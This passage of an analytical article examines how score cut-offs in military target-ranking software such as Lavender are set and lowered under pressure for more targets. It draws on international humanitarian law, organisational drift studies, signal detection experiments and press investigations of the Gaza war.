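Wolf's 2025 article applies the duty to verify in Article 57 to targeting software. Wolf divides the process into stages. A force decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, chooses a method for sorting people into that class, chooses the features to sort by, and does the sorting. It then identifies and locates each person it has classed as a target. Wolf argues that the duty applies to every stage because a failure at any of them can lead to an attack on a civilian. Even a force that classifies people carefully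 can attack the wrong target if it identifies targets carelessly. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

Wolf treats setting the cut-off as a precaution in its own right and calls it the choice of the sufficient probability. In his example, people who match every feature on a list are real targets 99% of the time, but half of all real targets do not match every feature. If the force accepts people who match 90% of the features, it finds more of the real targets it would have missed but also marks more civilians. Wolf says the commander must quantify both effects and weigh them.

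Wolf thinks this weighing is lawful because the treaty requires only "feasible" precautions. He takes a precaution to be feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the share of wrong names. It would spare ten people per hundred names on a list where 20 in 100 are wrong, but only one per two hundred on a list where one in 100 is wrong. The same delay might therefore be obligatory for the first list but not for the second. A force that has never measured its errors can't make this comparison, so Wolf lists measuring them as the first possible precaution.

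The calculation accounts for human review through what Wolf calls the detection rate, the share of the software's false positives that the operator catches. An operator can catch them by asking whether the case looks right or by checking something the software has not already used. The rate depends heavily on what the operator checks. The only check that press reports describe for Lavender is confirming that a proposed target is male, which catches women the software has marked but no civilian men.

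If a method produces an extremely high share of wrong names and the operators do not correct it, Wolf says that using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however great the military disadvantage of avoiding it. Below that error rate, he does not say how many missed fighters are acceptable for each civilian spared, so two honest commanders could follow his method and choose different cut-offs. His article is more useful for showing that the cut-off is a legal decision, for which a named person should be able to produce the figures and reasoning, rather than a technical setting to be left to an engineer.

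### Letting capacity decide

A force can avoid the weighing and pass on as many names as its analysts can review or its aircraft can strike. This is easy to administer, but the standard of evidence then depends on the size of the staff. In the invented population, a staff that can handle 10,606 names gets everyone who scores above 3.0, of whom 87% are members. When it finishes those and takes another batch of the same size, the cut-off falls from 3.0 to 2.5, and only 54% of the new names are members.

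Capacity can properly set an upper limit on the length of the list. If the cost rule would admit 40 people a day and the analysts can review only 20 properly, the force should raise the cut-off until 20 remain. Being able to review 80 would not be a reason to lower it. The right cut-off is the higher of the one the costs justify and the one the reviewers can handle.

Wolf's reading of "feasible" complicates this a little, because it lets a force count the extra staff and time needed for longer reviews as a military disadvantage. But a force that is short of reviewers can also send them fewer names. It would then miss more fighters, which is also a military disadvantage, and the commander has to weigh that against the civilians whom hurried reviewers would wrongly approve as targets.

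### When a commander may lower the bar

The best argument for lowering a cut-off is that the danger has increased. Suppose reliable intelligence shows that an armed group will attack a town tomorrow. Each fighter the force misses may now kill several people, including civilians. If C2 quadruples, a ratio of 19 to 1 becomes 4.75 to 1, and the cut-off falls from 95% to 83%. A commander who keeps it at 95% is also making a choice about who dies, and that choice puts the people in the town at greater risk.

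Schmitt and Schauss defend this reasoning on legal grounds. They propose that an attack is lawful when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. For a strike on one person, the chance that the weapon kills is the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. This leaves the cost rule, where C1 is the harm of killing a civilian and C2 is the military value of killing the real target, reduced by any doubt that his death would have the desired effect. They caution against applying their formulas mechanically. They base their approach on the law of proportionality, under which a greater military advantage can justify more incidental harm to civilians.

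The ICRC's guidance also lets the required certainty vary with urgency and with the danger to the attacker's own forces. Even Haque's scale requires less certainty when the danger is greater, though never less than his minimum. On that scale, a soldier who sees three armed men threatening nobody at the moment may attack only if he is reasonably convinced they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a substantially greater number of people, a reasonable belief is enough.

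A commander may also lower the software's cut-off because stronger evidence comes later in the process. A low cut-off for opening a file can be harmless if nobody strikes without further evidence, such as an intercepted order and a source who knows the target. In a commentary for RUSI, Noah Sylvia recommends this kind of corroboration unless the software's certainty is close to 100%, and preferably even then.

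The strongest reply is that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters cannot be weighed against military gain. Proportionality concerns bystanders near a lawful target, but a misidentified civilian is the target, and the law forbids making civilians the object of attack however large the advantage. Wolf himself points out that a state cannot excuse an intentional attack on a civilian object by arguing that restraint would have been too burdensome. A mistaken strike is not an intentional attack on a civilian, but a commander who sets the cut-off to include a group of people, knowing that nearly half of them are civilians, can predict roughly how many mistaken strikes will follow.

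The rule that weighs a target's value against the harm of killing a civilian also sets no minimum. If someone values a target at nine times the harm of wrongly killing a civilian, the rule permits striking anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a target. Just above that cut-off, almost nine people in ten are civilians. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation can never be enough, but that still allows many low cut-offs. Haque's minimum rules out many of these. He also argues that the cut-off should rise quickly as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. *Deontological Distinction in War* objects that this counts the same moral difference twice, once in setting the minimum and again in raising the cut-off above it.

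I find the reply convincing on the need for a minimum, and the commander's argument convincing above that minimum. The two sides are closer than they seem on the cases that fill a long target list. Schmitt and Schauss say that a degree of doubt acceptable in an attack to disrupt the enemy's command might rule out an attack on a lower-level fighter. Haque might require near certainty before an attack on a member who does only minor administrative work. On either view, a force that extends its list from commanders to junior members should raise its cut-off.

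A shortage of targets does not justify a lower cut-off, because it does not make the next fighter more dangerous or the next civilian's death less serious. If the force has already struck the most important members, those who remain are probably worth less, and the cut-off should rise. A commander might answer that constant strikes keep the enemy off balance, so tempo has a value of its own. But the law allows a commander to count only what strikes on real members contribute, so this is a claim that C2 has risen, and it needs evidence.

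### A test for a justified change

Anyone reviewing a lower cut-off can ask what new fact about costs, evidence or errors supports it.

| Reason for lowering the cut-off | What has changed | What the force should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| The group is about to attack | The cost of a miss | Intelligence that predates the change, and the area and period it covers |
| Few people just below the old cut-off turned out to be civilians | Knowledge of errors | A random sample from that band, checked against independent evidence |
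| Analysts now require a second independent source | Evidence added later | The share of known civilians whom they reject |
| Calibration showed that the scores were too low | What a score means | Scored cases with known answers from the present population |
| The list has run out | Neither cost, nor the evidence | Nothing could justify the change on this ground |
| Headquarters wants more targets per day | Neither cost, nor the evidence | Nothing could justify the change on this ground |
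| More aircraft are available | Capacity only | Nothing could justify the change on this ground |

The size of the change has to match the reason for it. If a miss becomes twice as harmful, that justifies lowering a 95% cut-off to about 90%. Lowering it to 70% would require a miss to become eight times as harmful. A reduction made because of a temporary threat should end when the threat does, so the record needs an expiry date or a condition for restoring the old cut-off.

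An unchanged cut-off needs the same scrutiny when conditions change. In the earlier example of wartime displacement, civilians' scores spread out while the cut-off stayed at 3.0. As a result, the chance that a person who scored exactly 3.0 was a member fell from 70% to 42%. To keep the same standard of evidence, the force would have had to raise the cut-off to about 3.8.

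## How demand for more targets lowers the cut-off

An order for more targets can lower the cut-off in at least seven ways, although it cannot justify lowering it. Most of these ways lower the cut-off in effect without changing the number on the screen. The calculations use the same invented population as before, in which a cut-off of 3.0 marks 10,606 people, 87% of them members.

### A quota

The most direct cause is a quota. When headquarters asks for a fixed number of targets, the system returns that many of its highest-ranked cases, and the lowest score on the list becomes the cut-off, so it can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose headquarters is used to getting 10,606 names and asks for as many from the sparser region mentioned earlier, where a cut-off of 3.0 returns only 2,276 names, 41% of them members. Filling the quota would lower the cut-off to about 2.37, and only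 16% of the people on the list would be members. If the force keeps the scores, the lowest score on each list would show this difference between the two regions, which a report that counts targets would miss.

Quotas weakened target lists long before ranking software existed. In the 1999 Kosovo air war, NATO had only about 100 approved targets at the start of the second week, according to *The Air War Unfolds*, a chapter of Benjamin Lambeth's RAND study of the campaign. When Yugoslavia did not give in, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, pressed planners to suggest 2,000. *Friction and Operational Problems*, another chapter, attributes the bombing of the Chinese embassy in considerable part to this pressure. A CIA division with no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in targeting made the agency's first nomination of the war. It had the right street address for a Yugoslav arms agency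 but chose the wrong building. One CIA analyst raised questions that nobody resolved, and doubts among working-level staff at the US military's European headquarters never reached senior officers. Nominations from units that had never made any before may therefore be another sign to look for, although the mistake in this case was a wrong location rather than a falling score.

A quota can also corrupt the record of results. In the Vietnam War, the Phoenix Program had quotas for "neutralising" members of the Viet Cong's covert political organisation by killing them, capturing them or getting them to defect. Citizendium's *Phoenix Program* says the quotas encouraged people to denounce others, sometimes to settle a grudge. A history quoted in *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011) says that the allies reported many people outside the organisation as members, and that the South Vietnamese often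 assigned high ranks to the dead. If the number of "commanders" killed rises as soon as a quota does, an investigator should check how the force determined their rank.

### The best cases run out

Even without a quota for each list, a steady rate of strikes uses up the strongest cases. At 250 strikes a day, a force that always takes the highest remaining score gets through the 10,606 people above 3.0 in 42 days. If it keeps up that rate, the evidence against its targets weakens as it moves down the list.

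| End of day | Score reached | Chance that the next person is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | over 99% |
| 42 | 3.0 | 70% |
| 85 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 174 | 2.0 | 16% |

A slipping cut-off would appear in the logs either as a constant number of targets each day with a steadily falling lowest score, or as a series of reductions to the written cut-off, each made when the target list was nearly empty.

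Before it had AI, Israel's air force would run out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from the military communications and intelligence association AFCEA, Tal Mimran recalls that "then you settle" for weaker intelligence. He thinks the Gospel system has solved this problem. It produces about 200 targets in a week to ten days, which would take 20 to 30 officers around 300 days, and he says the 200th is essentially as good as the first.

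In the invented population, he would be right about the 200th person, who has a 99.7% chance of being a member, but the chance falls to 70% for the 10,606th person and 41% for the 21,210th. Software can find more good cases, but it also lets a force use them up faster.

New information may add names to the list. If 50 new people a day cross 3.0, the list lasts 53 days instead of 42, after which the force can strike only 50 a day without lowering the cut-off. But some of them will have crossed by chance. As an extreme case, suppose everyone's score varies randomly from week to week, and the force strikes everyone who scores above 3.0 in any week. By the tenth week it has struck most of the members, but more than 1,300 new non-members still cross 3.0 each week. Only one in five of that week's names is a member, even though the cut-off has not changed. Real scores are steadier, so the share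 of members would fall more slowly.

### A wider definition and looser labels

When a list runs short, a force can also lengthen it by changing who counts as a member of the armed group. Suppose 500 of the 1,350 non-members above 3.0 work for the group's civilian ministries, and headquarters decides to treat such employees as members. The list stays the same, but its precision on paper rises from 87% to 92%. More of the people just below 3.0 now count as members too, which makes a lower cut-off easier to defend. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army's working definition of a Hamas operative varied in this way. The evidence of such a change is in orders and lists of target categories, and a sudden improvement in accuracy without a software change is a reason to check them.

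The wider definition has a larger effect once engineers use it to label training data, because the software then gives higher scores to anyone who resembles the added group. Suppose 50,000 civil servants and aid workers have phone records like those of the ministry employees, and retraining raises their average score from 0 to 1. The number of non-members above 3.0 then rises from 1,350 to about 2,420, and precision falls to 79%. The log records a new software version but the same cut-off. An inspector can detect the change by scoring the same old cases with both versions and checking which groups score higher with the new one.

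A force that trains software on its own strike records faces a similar problem. If it records people it killed by mistake as members of the enemy group, as the allies did under the Phoenix Program, the next version of the software will count those deaths as successes and flag more people like the ones killed.

### Weaker evidence behind the same number

A force that samples its list at a cut-off of 3.0 and finds that 87% are members may start to call the software "87% accurate", as though the figure were fixed. Repeating the check takes time and might produce a worse number, so a force under pressure keeps using the old figure after it lowers the cut-off. At 2.0 the system marks 43,494 people. A commander who still believed the 87% would expect about 5,500 of them to be non-members, but the true number is 22,750. An investigator can find this mistake by comparing the date and cut-off of the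 check with the record of changes to the cut-off. Another warning sign is the same percentage appearing in briefings month after month.

War also changes the population the software scores. In the earlier example of wartime displacement, precision at an unchanged cut-off of 3.0 fell to 60%. The list also grew by 46%, which headquarters may mistake for success. Demand for targets did not directly cause the displacement, but it discourages recalibrating the scores, because that would shorten the list. If the extra names lead to more strikes and the strikes displace more people, the error grows. Regularly rescoring a group of known civilians would show more of them crossing the cut-off.

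An enemy can deliberately change the population of objects being scored. *Friction and Operational Problems* reports that Serbian forces in Kosovo made decoy tanks from milk-carton material and set up wood-burning stoves with their chimneys angled like gun barrels. They put water inside some decoys so that, when heated by the sun, it would imitate a vehicle's infrared signature. Decoys like these make an object with a given score less likely to be a tank.

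The last way is to stop requiring corroboration. Suppose analysts used to ask for a second, independent source that confirms 90% of members but only 10% of non-members. Confirmation from such a source multiplies the odds of membership by nine. For someone who scores exactly 3.0, the odds are 2.4 to 1 without it and about 21 to 1 with it, so dropping the requirement lowers the chance that the person is a member from 96% to 70%. To restore the old standard with the score alone, the force would have to raise the cut-off to nearly 3.9. A second source that relied on the same intercepts as the software would add less, so losing it would matter less. After the requirement is dropped, the files should show fewer sources per case and less time between the system's flag and the approval.

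The count of Yugoslav tanks hit in Kosovo shows how much an evidence requirement can affect a total. US Air Force investigators found 26 wrecks they counted as tanks. Their total rose to 93 when they included strikes supported by other evidence, such as cockpit video and satellite images. They believed another 60 attacks had succeeded but could not validate them under Clark's criteria. The officer who directed the count said his team had claimed only successes with several sources, but the chapter, citing *Newsweek*, reports that many rested on a single source. The incentive was similar to that in target ranking, although these counts covered past strikes and did not decide whom to attack. Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that tank kills had become the war's "measure of merit".

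### Why small steps go unnoticed

Suppose a force lowers its cut-off from 3.0 to 2.0 in ten steps of 0.1. The first step reduces precision from 87% to 85%, and no later step reduces it by more than five percentage points. If the force checks 300 names after each step, chance alone could easily produce differences that large between checks. A reviewer who compares each result only with the previous one may never see a clear change, even though precision falls from 87% to 48% over the ten steps.

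In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a comparable process at NASA before it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers knew for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed Challenger's booster rockets, and that foam was breaking off and striking the shuttles. The warnings were hard to read because a damaged flight might be followed by a clean one, some incidents seemed too unusual to recur, and others happened so often that they became routine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers tried sealing the joints with heat-resistant putty and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from the standard.

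Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident and drew on official reports and conversations with NASA personnel. She found that senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, so each review tended to ratify the teams' earlier judgement. A legal adviser who sees only a summary prepared by the targeting staff is in much the same position. She also found that NASA stopped flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but that schedule pressure prevailed when the danger was ambiguous. The danger of slightly lowering a score cut-off is ambiguous in the same way.

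Rasmussen (1997) offers a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drawing on decades of research on industrial risk and on accidents such as the Chernobyl disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People at work have some freedom in how they do a task, and they keep trying small variations. Managers reward the variations that save money, and workers prefer those that save effort. Over time, these pressures move ordinary practice towards the limit of what is safe. A safety campaign pushes practice back from that limit only while the campaign lasts.

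Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. If one safeguard fails while the others hold, nothing visibly goes wrong, so nobody restores it. Before the Zeebrugge accident, the people responsible for passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking each made decisions to suit their own department, and none of them could see the combined risk. In targeting, engineers may accept a lower score because analysts will check each target, and analysts may check less because a lawyer and a commander still have to approve the strike.

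*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift when managers press for better performance. The result is evidence that the explanation is coherent, but the modellers built the simulation from Rasmussen's account, so it can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

The closest military parallel occurred on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) reports that a radar aircraft was on duty to provide threat warning and control for the operation's aircraft, including the helicopters. Its crew nevertheless believed they were not responsible for controlling the Black Hawks, according to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, an encyclopaedia article. One of them told investigators that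 "no one is responsible" for tracking the helicopters.

Investigators found no single culprit in almost two years. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* distinguishes this from Rasmussen's idea. In Snook's account, local units adapt the rules to their own circumstances until their practices no longer fit together, and this can happen without general pressure to cut costs. The case supports the claim that a check can survive on paper after people have stopped doing it. But it is a single accident that concerns who was watching the helicopters, and it does not show that a demand for strikes lowered a standard of evidence.

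Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook all started from disasters and worked backwards, so their studies show how drift can happen but not how many organisations under similar pressure kept their standards. Drift is probably harder to stop in targeting than in the cases they studied, because mistakes can go unnoticed. Everyone could see that the ferry had capsized and the shuttle had been lost, but a force that kills the wrong man may record him as a member of the targeted group and never learn otherwise.

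### Experiments on people's criteria

Psychologists have measured how easily a person's standard of evidence shifts. In signal detection theory, the criterion is the strength of evidence at which someone says "yes, it's there", so it works like a cut-off in software. On the usual scale, zero is neutral, and a lower value means the person says yes more readily.

People tend to lower their criterion when they expect targets to be frequent. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people looked for a target that was present in either 20% or 80% of trials. Their average criterion was 0.53 when targets were rare and 0.20 when they were frequent. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two experiments, with 43 and 39 people, on detecting a barely perceptible touch. The researchers told participants in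 advance how likely a touch was, and in both experiments the criterion was 0.21 lower when they had said it was likely. If a shift of that size moved the cut-off in the invented population from 3.0 to 2.79, the number of non-members marked would nearly double, from 1,350 to about 2,600.

Analysts can reasonably approve candidates more readily when targets are more common. Doing so is dangerous when they expect more targets because of an order. An analyst who hears that headquarters needs 250 targets today may conclude that there are 250 to find.

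People also adjust too little when the frequency changes. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, participants sorted items from a common and a rare category. The optimal value on the study's measure of bias was 3, but participants averaged 1.34 or 1.15, depending on their training. They moved closer to the optimum with practice but remained far short of it. Analysts used to a list full of real targets might similarly be slow to become stricter after the force has struck most of them.

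Experimenters also use payoffs to shift the criterion. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* paid participants for each correct answer in a memory test and varied the penalties for errors to make them more or less willing to say that they recognised an item. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* encouraged people to report a stimulus by penalising a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm. Under the cost rule, a person facing that penalty should say yes when the probability that the stimulus is present reaches 17%, instead of the 50% that applies when both errors are equally bad. An analyst whose superiors shout about missed targets but never mention wrong ones has the same incentive to say yes at a lower probability.

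The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They had no measurable bias with eight or six seconds per pair, but leaned towards saying "same" with four or two seconds. An earlier study, *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, compared limits from ten seconds down to two and found no overall effect on the criterion. The criterion instead depended on whether the limits got tighter or looser during the session, so the bias may have come partly from time spent on the task.

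The experiment with rare and frequent targets also threatened people with an electric shock, which made them better at perceiving the target but did not change their criterion. All these experiments show that a person's standard can shift without bad faith, but they used simple tasks with no lives at stake, so their numbers do not transfer to targeting staff.

### When demand raises the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off does not always give a force more targets. Suppose 250 new names a day score above 3.0, and the numbers at lower cut-offs grow in the same proportions as in the invented population. Suppose also that reviewers take names in no particular order, approve every member and reject every non-member.

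| Cut-off | Names per day | Approved if staff can review 250 | Approved if staff can review 500 | Approved if staff pass every name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 250 | 218 | 218 | 250 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 177 | 354 | 500 |
| 2.0 | 1,025 | 119 | 238 | 1,025 |

With 250 reviews a day, lowering the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.0 almost halves the number of approved targets, because reviewers spend more of their time rejecting people. A commander who cared only about output would keep the cut-off at 3.0, or raise it to 3.0 if it had been lower. With 500 reviews a day, output is highest at 2.5. In general, let S(c) be the number of names a day above cut-off c, V the number that staff can review, and a(c) the share of those names that they approve. Daily output is then

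min(S(c), V) × a(c)

When the list length S(c) is smaller than the review capacity V, reviewers have time to spare and a lower cut-off produces more targets. When S(c) is larger than V, a lower cut-off only reduces a(c), so output peaks where the two are equal. If reviewers start with the highest scores, lowering the cut-off further adds names that nobody reaches, and output stays the same. Some banks have limited their alerts about suspicious customers because investigators could not keep up.

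This restraint disappears if the force can shorten the review. In the last column, staff pass every name, so lowering the cut-off keeps adding targets. A force with too few reviewers may therefore first reduce the time they spend on each case, and only then lower the cut-off.

In an Opinio Juris article, Christopher Elliott notes that Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its 2023 air campaign, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they had reviewed every target, each would have had about 17 minutes per case. The estimate is uncertain, and Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some targets beforehand. A former military lawyer objected in the comments that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. If he is right, a shortage of lawyers would not have limited the number of strikes.

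An outside authority that can refuse targets is harder to get around. In the first week of the Kosovo war, Clark asked to bomb the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade, and NATO's political leaders refused, calling such strikes premature. *The Air War Unfolds* reports that the approved list still grew by about 20% that week, so the leaders slowed its growth but did not stop it. Demand for targets continued, and Clark's later request for 2,000 put pressure on the staff who nominated them.

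Whether the cut-off falls or rises depends on what is scarce. If aircraft and bombs are plentiful, reviews are quick and commanders count strikes, suitable targets are scarce and the cut-off should tend to fall. If bombs are scarce, or each case needs a long, mandatory review, weak cases waste bombs or review time, and the cut-off should hold or rise. This can change during a war. A force may start with more good targets than it can strike, then come under pressure to lower its cut-off a few weeks later, when it has struck most of them and more aircraft have arrived.

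## What is known about the cut-off in Gaza

Only one person who worked with a target-ranking system has publicly described lowering its cut-off because commanders wanted more targets. He is an Israeli intelligence officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. He and five other anonymous officers, all of whom had served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation that +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published in April 2024. Later reporting supports much of what B. says about the pressure for targets and the hurried checks, but no other witness has publicly confirmed the lower cut-off. The Israeli military denies using such a system.

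### From a threshold to 37,000 names

The clearest evidence that Israeli intelligence set a cut-off is a recording from before the war. In 2023 an officer known as "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. He described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The army had first used it in Gaza in May 2021. In the footage, which +972 Magazine obtained along with his slides, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The magazine added in brackets that he meant the threshold for attacking a target. But Yoav also stressed that people make the decisions, so he may have meant the threshold for showing a name to an analyst.

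According to the six officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, using surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. At first the army used it only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90% of them. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers blanket approval to adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind each rating.

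B. said that superiors kept shouting for more targets, that his unit got through them very quickly, and that on a day without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The magazine again added in brackets that the missing targets were people whose ratings were high enough to authorise a strike. B. does not say what the cut-off was before or after, who approved the change, how often it happened or how many people died because of it. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six interviews, includes his remarks about the pressure but not the sentence about the lower threshold.

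B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people, but the number changed all the time, depending on where the army set the bar for "what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, the machine started returning police officers and civil defence workers. His account could describe a lower cut-off score, a wider definition or both. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on such people, so the army may not have struck everyone it marked.

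Several officers said the only remaining check on junior targets was that the person was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

Another officer responded to a drop in the number of attacks by adding about 1,200 people to the software that alerted the army when a target came home. He did this on his own initiative, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". As far as his account shows, he did not change any scores. An investigator who looked only for a signed order lowering the cut-off would miss a change like this.

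The evidence for these claims is uneven:

| Claim in the April 2024 investigation | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Unit 8200 ranked people by likeness to militants and set a threshold | Recording and slides of the 2023 lecture |
| Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 | "Sources", number not given |
| A hand check found 90% accuracy, and blanket approval followed | "Sources", number not given |
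| Officers attacked at a lower threshold when targets ran short | B. alone |
| The list reached 37,000 people | Four officers |
| A wider definition brought in police and civil defence workers | B.; a source close to the training team separately describes loose labels |
| Checking that the target was male was enough | Several officers |
| The check took about 20 seconds | B. alone |

B. was a senior officer describing his own unit's work, which makes his account stronger than hearsay. He said he trusted the system more than he would trust a soldier who had just lost a friend, so he was not simply an opponent of it. But he had also come to believe that the killing made Israel less safe, which was one of his reasons for speaking. His remark about the threshold is one man's recollection, and no published document supports it.

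B.'s report of a shortage also seems to conflict with what another officer, C., told the magazine. C. said that if a strike on a junior militant did not go ahead, another 36,000 targets were waiting. Both statements could be true if the shortage came first and the army then lengthened the list by lowering the cut-off. Or the shortage may have been of marked men who were at home on a given night, because the army preferred to bomb them there. A lower cut-off would then have increased the number of men it could strike at home.

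The dates are uncertain too. A third officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending about when the blanket approval was given, and a lower cut-off would have affected fewer strikes. Another officer said the army did not extend home tracking to everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza.

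### What the 90% check could not show

With a sample of several hundred, chance alone would probably shift the result by only a few percentage points. The larger problem is that the check covered the list at only one setting. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 adjusted Lavender's algorithm and search parameters during the first few weeks and then did the check. If officers later lowered the cut-off, as B. describes, they added people who could not have been in the sample.

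Suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, a figure invented for this example. At 90% accuracy, 2,000 of them would be wrong. Lowering the cut-off until the list reached 37,000 would add 17,000 people, and the total number of mistakes would depend on how many of the added people were members.

| Share of the added people who are members | People wrongly marked on the longer list | Accuracy of the longer list |
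|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,400 | 85% |
| 50% | 10,500 | 72% |
| 20% | 15,600 | 58% |

Anyone still relying on the 90% figure would expect 3,700 mistakes in every row. None of the quoted officers mentions the check being repeated after the cut-off changed.

One Lavender user, describing the reasoning at the time, said that even without being sure that the machine was right about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". That is fair for the average person on the list that staff checked, but not for someone the army added because it had lowered the cut-off that day to get more targets.

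The definition of a correct identification is also unclear. +972 Magazine first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and later says the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so if the checkers accepted any affiliation, they would have counted a ministry clerk as correct, and fewer than 90% of the sample would have been fighters. The source close to the training team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Checkers who counted such employees as militants would not have recorded them as errors.

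The check may also have missed cases where a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, which B. considered the most common mistake. If staff verified only that the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have marked such a case correct, even though the strike would kill whoever was carrying the phone. If the names were 90% accurate and one in ten correctly marked men had passed on his phone, only 81% of strikes would have been aimed at the right person.

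### "Simply a database"

The Guardian published the military's fullest early reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people whom the army may attack. The military says that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether somebody is one.

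That last denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which a Unit 8200 commander described software that rated people by their similarity to militants. It could be literally true if the army had stopped using that software, or if it doesn't consider a similarity score a prediction. Even if Lavender is a database, it could store a score for every person, and an officer could search it for everyone who scored above 80.

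The two accounts could both be true if Lavender was used very early in the process. The officers would then be right about what they saw, and later reviewers would have caught many of the mistakes. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source says that the analysts take no part in planning the strike, that lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and that anonymous witnesses usually know only the intelligence stage.

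This reasonably explains how an intelligence officer could mistake an early estimate of civilian deaths for the number a commander finally accepted, but it is less convincing for mistaken identity. A lawyer or commander can spot a wrongly marked man only if the file contains something besides his rating, and the officers complain that it often did not.

A second explanation is that practice differed from the rules and from one unit to another. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and a review of dozens of military records. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said a listing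 in Lavender was enough in other units. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The second explanation fits more of the testimony, because the military mostly describes its directives, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. The testimony doesn't establish how many units departed from the rules. As RUSI points out, nobody can fully test the reports without access to the army's systems.

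### More witnesses to the pressure and the missing checks

In December 2024 The Washington Post published its own investigation, for which it interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them confirmed that Lavender gave each person a score for how likely he was to be a militant. Two said that staff had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

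One of the Post's sources thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work". Dropping a required source lowers the effective cut-off, although nobody has published the figures needed to calculate by how much for Lavender. This is still better evidence of a lowered standard than B.'s remark, because two people describe the same rule, its old and new values, and roughly when it changed.

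The Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, so not every check took 20 seconds. That range covers buildings as well as people, and checks in B.'s unit may still have been shorter.

The Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms and recommends targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. Two people told the Post that this let the army keep bombing without interruption after the original bank ran low. In November 2023 the army announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. These accounts are good evidence that software sustained the pace of bombing,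 but none of them describes anyone lowering a cut-off in the Gospel.

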